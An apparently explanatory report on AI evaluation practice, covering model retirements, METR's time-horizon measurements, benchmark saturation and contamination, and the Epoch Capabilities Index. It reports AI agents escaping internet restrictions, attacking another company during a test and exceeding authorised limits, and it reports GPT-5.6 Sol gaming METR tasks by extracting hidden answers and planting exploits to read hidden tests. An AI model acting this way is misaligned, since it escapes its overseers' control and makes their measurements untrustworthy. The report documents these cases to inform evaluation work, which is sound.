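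Evaluators have partial ways around model retirements. Microsoft's Azure service has a separate retirement calendar for OpenAI's models, and Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they host. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Models with openly available weights stay usable as long as someone has a copy and the hardware to run it. Evaluators can also save every answer and regrade it later, though this doesn't help with new tasks.

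The safest approach is probably to run each new test on every model still available as soon as the test is ready. A team that waits for a model's retirement notice may have only two months to test it, while several new flagships also need attention.

### Pauses and a shelved release

In 2026 developers also deliberately slowed some of their work. For two weeks in August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for models intended for deployment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause came after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

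OpenAI began a second, broader pause in September after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

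OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Reuters (2026) reported this on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

The release calendar barely shows any of this. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol the day after the Reuters story and GPT-6.1 Terra in late October. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figures that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

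If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model, the delay was at most seven weeks. The 75 days between the two Astra releases are longer than OpenAI's median gap, but GPT-5.6 came 77 days after GPT-5.5 without any announced pause. A halt in training may also take months to affect releases, because developers can keep releasing models they have already trained. The September pause could still affect releases in 2027.

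Developers can evidently hold back a model when their own tests go badly, and outside evaluators could gain time if developers did so more often. But nobody outside OpenAI could have planned for its releases in autumn 2026. An evaluator who had set aside October to test GPT-6.1 Astra would have had no OpenAI flagship to test that month, and a different one in mid-November.

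## METR's time horizons and other tests that models outgrow

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has run something like a rolling intercomparison since March 2025. It gives frontier models a common set of tasks and plots their results on one chart, based on how long the same work takes a skilled person. METR has had to fix both the tasks and the calculation, and by May 2026 the best models had outgrown the tasks.

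### Measuring difficulty in human time

A METR task is a self-contained piece of work that a program can mark. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR measures how hard a task is by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses expert estimates.

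The AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon. In a March 2026 note on its statistical assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

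Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the formula gives:

| Task length | (t/h)^β | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 4 | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, its 50% horizon would still be two hours, but its 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes.

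METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual results most probable. It also gives each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so 16 variations on one problem together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

METR (2026) points out that the horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently, though people often read it that way. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a freelancer than for an employee who knows the code.

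A model's chance of success on an individual task at its horizon can be far from even. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR would therefore learn more from new tasks of the same length than from more attempts at the same tasks.

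### How quickly a new model gets a result

METR says about 1,000 runs should in theory take around a day. In practice, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up access, choose a harness that suits the model, restart runs when something breaks, and review suspicious successes by hand.

METR's log lists 11 of the flagships in the release calendar. The median gap between a model's release and its result was 25 days. METR added o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 within a day of release, while Gemini 3 Pro took 77 days. METR sometimes has access before release and sometimes starts late, so these gaps don't measure how long its evaluations take.

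GPT-5.2 led METR's published time-horizon chart for only 16 days. METR added it on 4 February 2026, 55 days after its release. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and on 20 February METR published that model's time horizon, which was about twice as long as GPT-5.2's.

METR does not promise to measure a time horizon for every model. In August 2026, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without one.

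### New tasks, new scores for old models

On 29 January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and left only 102 of the original tasks unchanged. It generally removed or revised tasks because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat on them.

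METR then tested older models again. Their scores moved, although the models were the same:

| Model | Horizon on the old suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

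Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error. But the estimates mostly fell for early models and rose for recent ones, which made progress look faster. Since the start of 2023, the longest horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

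METR could re-estimate time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models on its old chart. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some needed a different harness, and others had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR tested two of the 14 on the new tasks just before their developer withdrew them. For the years before 2023, it had to join the old estimates to the new ones.

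METR also changed the harness, moving from its own testing software to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old one. METR needed this comparison to know that the switch explained only a small part of the changes in the table.

### An error in the curve

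The next revision, on 3 March 2026, changed only the calculation. METR's software had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve flatter than the data justified and raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. Correcting this cut recent models' values by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR had stored the results of every attempt, so it could correct the error by recalculating all the horizons, without running any model again. The REF can similarly recalculate a diagnostic from archived climate output.

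The curve can also give odd results when the software has no mistakes. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people only a few minutes. Under the formula, such failures are extremely unlikely for a strong model, so METR's software flattens the whole curve to fit them. When METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's record became strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine.

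METR tried other curves and found that reasonable ones lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. These estimates stayed within the published margins of error, but only because the margins are very wide.

### Five long tasks

Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a test that models had nearly saturated. She also warned readers not to take the 12 hours literally. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she considered that forecast much too conservative.

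Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't to bracket the model's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures from which to set an upper limit. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30.

A rough calculation shows how little five tasks can tell METR. Metavert gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, which together with a 50% horizon of 12 hours implies a β of about 0.67. With that slope, the formula predicts these success rates for two models, one with twice the horizon of the other:

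| Task length | Model with a 12-hour horizon | Model with a 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 89% |
| 16 hours | 45% | 57% |

On five 16-hour tasks, the better model would pass about 0.6 more than the other on average. If each model either always passes or always fails a given task, the number it passes varies with METR's choice of tasks, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly twice the expected difference between the models. With 50 such tasks, the expected difference would be nearly six and the standard deviation about 3.5. METR has more one-hour tasks, but both models pass most of them.

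On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its time-horizon chart. It listed a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. "At least 16 hours" means that METR's best estimate was above the range where it trusted its task suite. The true horizon could still be below 16 hours, since the interval starts at 8.5.

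In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already called Time Horizon 1.1 nearly saturated. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, yet the May notice came 99 days after the suite's release.

### Why METR didn't just write more tasks

Long tasks are expensive to create, and so is measuring how long people take to complete them. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors says the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable. METR had human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite and estimated the rest. Three successful attempts at a 40-hour task would take 120 hours of expert time, and failed attempts would add to that.

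The estimates are also rough. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated more often than not, because an overestimate can put a task at the top of the list. METR calculated that correcting for this noise could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, but put little weight on the exact figures.

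A correction in the other direction accounts for people who tried a task and failed. METR's averages leave them out, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that this correction raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

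The trend is steadier than the individual values because some errors don't affect it. If METR overestimates every task's length by 50%, every horizon is also 50% too long, but the doubling time is the same. An error in only the long tasks wouldn't cancel out, because only recent models' horizons depend on those tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test one such possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. A safety evaluator can't rely on the steadiness of the trend to tell whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

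### One model, three horizons

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with three estimates of its time horizon, because METR could not settle how to treat cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests.

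| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of work at 40 hours a week.

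Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a problem. METR usually counts them as failures, which may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgment is reasonable, but it is no longer an independent measurement on a common set of tasks.

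The problem affected more than one model. Metavert reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026 found at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate on review. METR therefore needs people as well as software to review results carefully as part of the measurement. METR also suspects that its prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so the rate of cheating may depend partly on the test.

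### The November update

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. In the full title, METR adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

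Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about one working week and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is two and a half times the "at least 16 hours" reported for Mythos Preview. But the Mythos Preview figure was a rough lower bound from a different test suite, so the ratio does not measure the rate of progress.

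The update came 196 days after METR warned about the old suite, and developers released nine flagship models in between. By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had been out for 78 days and GPT-6.2 Astra for three. METR takes a week or two to test a model, so the test runs evidently didn't cause the delay. The delay resembles the modelling centres' wait for forcings in CMIP.

In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

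Such tasks could stay informative for longer because models have more room to improve on them, but they are slower and more subjective to mark. A program can mark thousands of attempted code repairs overnight, whereas a researcher has to read each proposed evaluation and judge whether it would be worth running. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

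### How long other tests lasted

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of them (97.6%), then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

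SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems on which scores had doubled in a year, appeared in August 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

| Test or experiment | Start | End | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026, saturated | 14 months |
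| Time Horizon 1.1, for the strongest models | January 2026 | May 2026, unreliable above 16 hours | just over 3 months |
| Carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year | 1999, in CMIP2 | still part of the DECK | 27 years so far |

CMIP6 took about two and a half years to choose its experiments, longer than either SWE-bench Verified or FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted. If AI evaluators spent that long agreeing on a test, models might be able to saturate it before it was first used.

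How long a test stays useful depends on who is using it. A developer of a small, cheap model could still learn something from SWE-bench Verified, and METR's suite still works for models with time horizons of an hour or two. The tests first stopped being informative for frontier models, which evaluators most wanted to measure.

### Saturated, contaminated or faulty

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the clearest case of saturation. A score of 42 out of 43 can be accurate and still useless for comparing GPT-6 Astra with a better model. Evaluators need harder problems, and repairing the existing ones or keeping them secret wouldn't help.

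A test of any difficulty can be contaminated, meaning that a model has trained on its items. Contamination also distorts comparisons between models, because one developer's training data may include the items while another's doesn't. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

METR looked for contamination by comparing results with and without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. For most models, excluding these tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to about seven. This drop looks suspicious, especially because the model's gains over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came almost entirely from one small group of tasks on AI research.

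But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised that group. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on this type of optimisation problem in other tests. METR suspects that a handful of tasks strongly influenced the result. The evidence favours that explanation, but Anthropic's assurance and METR's simple checks can't rule out indirect exposure, such as training on discussions of the solutions.

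A faulty benchmark problem gives the wrong mark whether or not the model has seen it. Some reject correct answers, while others have loopholes that let a model pass without solving the problem. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The real limit is probably higher, since the flawed tests may accept some correct solutions.

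Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen above 80% by then, so flaws in the test probably caused some of the remaining failures. A model that had memorised the expected solutions could pass a flawed task that a better programmer failed, so among the top scorers, the weaker model may rank higher.

Faults are also common in carefully made tests. Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems across all tiers. The 5% score at launch and the 97.6% score in September 2026 are therefore from different versions of the test, although the corrections could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

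### Experiments without a top score

Climate scientists use the DECK's two idealised carbon dioxide experiments to measure how strongly and how quickly a model responds, and neither experiment has a maximum score. The experiment in which CESM2 was about twice as sensitive as NorESM2-LM could also measure a model that warmed by 8°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

The experiment of doubling carbon dioxide in a climate model also remains useful as models improve. In the late 1980s, models' estimates of the resulting warming differed by a factor of three, and the CMIP6 estimates still differed by at least a factor of two. If all the models gave the same estimate, the experiment would no longer distinguish between them, but researchers would still want the estimate.

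CMIP has published its experiment instructions for decades, but they contain no answer key, and the only way to find a climate model's response is to run it. A modelling centre could adjust its model towards a sensitivity it finds plausible, but that would change the simulated climate, and other diagnostics might reveal the change.

Like these experiments, METR's time horizon has no maximum, since a task could take a person a month or ten years. But METR has to write and time tasks for every part of the range it wants to measure, while climate modellers can apply the same increase in carbon dioxide to any model.

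AI evaluators can also measure a response, as ARC Prize did when it ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort. On the harness with OpenAI's features, however, every score was too close to the maximum to show much about how effort affected performance. A response curve can therefore still saturate if the test has a maximum score.

METR has tried a measure without a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and people are cheaper above it. METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

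Six AI models started from the contest's March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR put the models' expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, using a very uncertain estimate that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain.

METR could still measure the difference between a future model that cuts the time by 5% from the same starting point and one that cuts it by 20%. But the contest is public and ongoing, so later models may train on improvements that people found after March 2026. METR could move the starting point to a newer record, but the remaining gains would probably be harder to find, and the new results would not be directly comparable with the old ones.

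## The Epoch Capabilities Index: comparing models that took different tests

METR could compare its old and new task suites because it had results from 14 models on both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to dozens of tests at once. If enough AI models have taken more than one test, Epoch AI can estimate how hard each test is and then compare models that have no test in common. CMIP doesn't need this step, because every participating climate model has to run the DECK.

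### From scores to capability

The statistical model behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each AI model m a capability C, and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α. These three numbers predict the score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how quickly the score rises around that point. Models far above it all score near 100% and those far below it near 0%, so the test is little use for comparing models within either group.

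The formula is easier to use in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% about 1, 88% about 2, and 27% about −1. If the slope is 1, a model's log-odds on a test equal its capability minus the test's difficulty.

METR's curve has the same form but uses the logarithms of time horizon and task length in place of capability and difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Ho and colleagues infer it from the AI models' scores. Inferring it is much cheaper, but the resulting scale has no natural unit such as hours.

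Suppose three models take two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 73% (log-odds 1) | not taken |
| Model 2 | 88% (log-odds 2) | 27% (log-odds −1) |
| Model 3 | not taken | 73% (log-odds 1) |

If the difficulty of test A is set to 0, model 1 has a capability of 1 and model 2 has a capability of 2. Model 2 is one unit below test B, so B's difficulty is 3. Model 3 is one unit above test B, so its capability is 4. That puts it three units above model 1, although the two have never taken the same test. The formula also predicts that model 3 would score about 98% on test A and model 1 about 12% on test B, and an evaluator could check both predictions.

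Without model 2, the two remaining scores are both 73%, and no model has taken both tests. If test B is as hard as test A, models 1 and 3 are equally capable. If B is three units harder, model 3 is far ahead, and if B is two units easier, model 3 is behind. All three possibilities fit the data perfectly.

### Fixing the scale

Even with many shared models, the scores determine only relative positions. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

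According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the public index uses more convenient numbers, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placing every other model relative to those two. The index has no maximum, so a better model can always score higher if some test is hard enough to show the difference.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index:

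| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models more sharply when their ability is close to the test's difficulty, but WeirdML covers a wider range of models. An index that has to last for years needs tests like WeirdML to connect old and new models.

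### The scores that go in

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Running every model on every test would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. They excluded models with three or fewer scores. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs and the rest from outside sources. The software took a few seconds to find the values that best fit the scores, so almost all the time needed to update such an index goes into testing the models.

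By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 13 tests that Epoch AI runs itself, 32 from external leaderboards, and 14 for which it relies on developers' reports. Most of these 14 are old tests, such as WinoGrande, which help place early models.

Before fitting the model, Epoch AI adjusts some scores. Guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch AI rescales the results so that 25% becomes 0% and 100% stays the same. A score of 70% then becomes 60%. It makes a similar adjustment at the top of the scale for tests with known errors. In the original FrontierMath Tier 4, 40% of the problems were faulty, which left a maximum of 60%, so a raw score of 30% counts as 50%.

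Epoch AI treats the corrected FrontierMath as a separate test in the index, with its own difficulty. If a model has taken both versions, only its score on the corrected one counts. Models that took only the original stay in the index and are linked to the others through all the other tests, so no one has to run a withdrawn model on the corrected problems.

### How uncertain the values are

The error bars in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper showed how far one estimate could move before the overall fit became 5% worse. They did not give a probability that the true value lay within the bars.

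Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which calculates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope together. For each model, Epoch publishes the average of the plausible capability values with a 90% interval. The method also estimates how noisy each test is. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores outside that range carry little information about its capability.

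The two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval therefore describes the uncertainty in its distance from those two. The intervals also depend on the formula being right, and they don't include the error that results if capability is not a single quantity.

When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new test, the results show that the test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. A new frontier model that does well on them may therefore get too high an index value until more models have taken the same tests.

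### Does the index predict anything?

Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which they had not used to produce the estimates. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both measures and used it to predict the time horizons of the rest. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on individual tests explained a median of 62%, across the 18 tests that had enough models in common with METR's data. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

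This was good evidence that the capability estimates reflected more than performance on the tests used to calculate them. The same comparison would be weaker evidence today, because METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 inputs.

The results also held under several changes to the method. Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of tests 100 times and got a median rate of progress of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as their main estimate of 0.55. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well, which supports the general approach more than the exact formula.

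### Old models with new values

Each update of the index recalculates all the models together, so a model's published value can change even if its own scores haven't. Epoch AI says that these shifts may be slight. The 2025 paper gives a sense of their size, because Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis after adding about 100 scores from before 2023:

| Model | Main estimate | With the older scores |
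|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 1.60 | 1.62 |

The order stayed the same, and neighbouring models mostly moved together. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 shrank by about 6%. A shift of 0.04 units is roughly one point on the public scale, and some models have taken the lead by less than that.

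Index values also shift when the estimates for the reference models change. Suppose GPT-5 is two units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the underlying scale, and a newer model is one unit above GPT-5, which gives it an index value of 160. If additional tests then raise the estimate for GPT-5 by 0.2 units, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition. The newer model drops almost three points, to about 157, even though its own estimate on the underlying scale hasn't changed.

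Epoch AI also changed its method in March 2026, when it stopped giving each effort setting its own value and began using a model's best result on each test, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. Anyone studying trends in the index should therefore take all the values from one edition. Checking a claim about which model was leading in a given month also requires that month's edition, since a recalculation can change the order of close competitors.

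### When a composite index starts again

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another widely used composite, instead uses the same set of tests for all its models. Artificial Analysis, an AI testing company, runs the tests and averages each model's scores. When it replaces a test, it issues a new version of the index.

Version 4.0 averaged ten tests and replaced three that the best models had largely mastered. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.2 led it with 51 points. On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1.1, in which Claude Opus 5 led with 63. This minor update used better models to grade answers, which raised scores slightly. A month later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 53.

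Both of September's leaders were newer than Opus 5, but the top score fell by ten points because the exam had become harder. Among other changes, Artificial Analysis had moved to a newer edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with one on business workflows. A chart that joined the two versions of the exam would wrongly suggest that frontier models were getting worse.

Version 5 followed by November and weighted knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. Sebastian Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which collects the scores in a gallery of models, marks a model as not available if it has no version 5 score, even if it had one on version 4.3.2. By version 5.0.1, the index had nine component tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

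The fixed exam is useful for choosing between current models because all models take the same tests, the average is easy to understand, and adding a new model does not change the other scores. It works badly for comparing models across several years, especially once developers have withdrawn the older ones. Artificial Analysis could link two versions of the exam by publishing results for the same models on both, but it would then need a statistical model much like Epoch AI's.

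### Is capability one number?

Epoch AI's main argument for a single scale is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 tests in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

These correlations probably exaggerate how much benchmarks agree about current models. As Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. If the sample includes GPT-4 and GPT-5, most tests will rank GPT-5 higher, but this is little evidence of whether the tests would agree on two models released in the same month.

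Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large common factor and a second that is only borderline significant. Models high on the second factor are good at working as agents but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Claude models. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than their capability estimates predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks models to identify places from images.

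The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab makes a stronger case against one dimension in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which adds human results to the data. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. A single scale can't rank people and these models correctly on both tests. A version with four abilities (fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests) predicted left-out scores much better.

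Part of that improvement probably comes from including people, who differ from AI models in their abilities far more than the models differ from one another. Estimating four abilities also requires more data than exist. Only 6% of the Policy Lab's table was filled, partly because it counted each effort setting as a separate test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the software arrived at different sets of abilities, so the Policy Lab had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

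Other researchers haven't settled the number of dimensions either. According to a technical blog on ADELE, another approach to evaluating AI, one study from 2023 found three underlying factors in language models' scores and another found only one. A single number seems adequate for a broad comparison over several years, but when two models are a few points apart, the mix of tests could easily decide which comes out ahead.

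*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects to the scale itself, arguing that the distances between models depend on modelling assumptions. It compares the scale to IQ scores, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as one from 115 to 130. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the scale linear, so that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but concedes that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. In the formula, a ten-point rise always changes the log-odds on a given test by the same amount, but the gain in usefulness or risk can vary.

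The critique also questions the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability grew nearly twice as fast after April 2024, and METR's time horizons show a similar change. But people write new tests in response to what models can already do, so both measures could be distorted in the same way. The method for detecting accelerations also produces false alarms, on average 38% of the time in simulated data with no acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible changes for further investigation.

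### Weak links between tests

In the three-model example, the comparison between models 1 and 3 depended on model 2's scores. If a better harness had raised model 2's score on test A from 88% to 95% and left its score on test B unchanged, test B would look almost one unit harder relative to test A. The gap between models 1 and 3 would then grow from 3 units to 3.9, even though neither model had been retested.

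A link also weakens when the shared model is too good for one of the tests. With a slope of 1, going from 73% to 74% corresponds to about 0.05 units of capability, but going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.7, so one badly worded question on an easy test could shift the estimate a lot. Saturated tests can therefore connect older models but help little in estimating the capability of the newest ones.

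Real indexes have many links, so an error in one matters less, but there can still be too few links. According to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. Too few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's values can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's, even though both use the same method.

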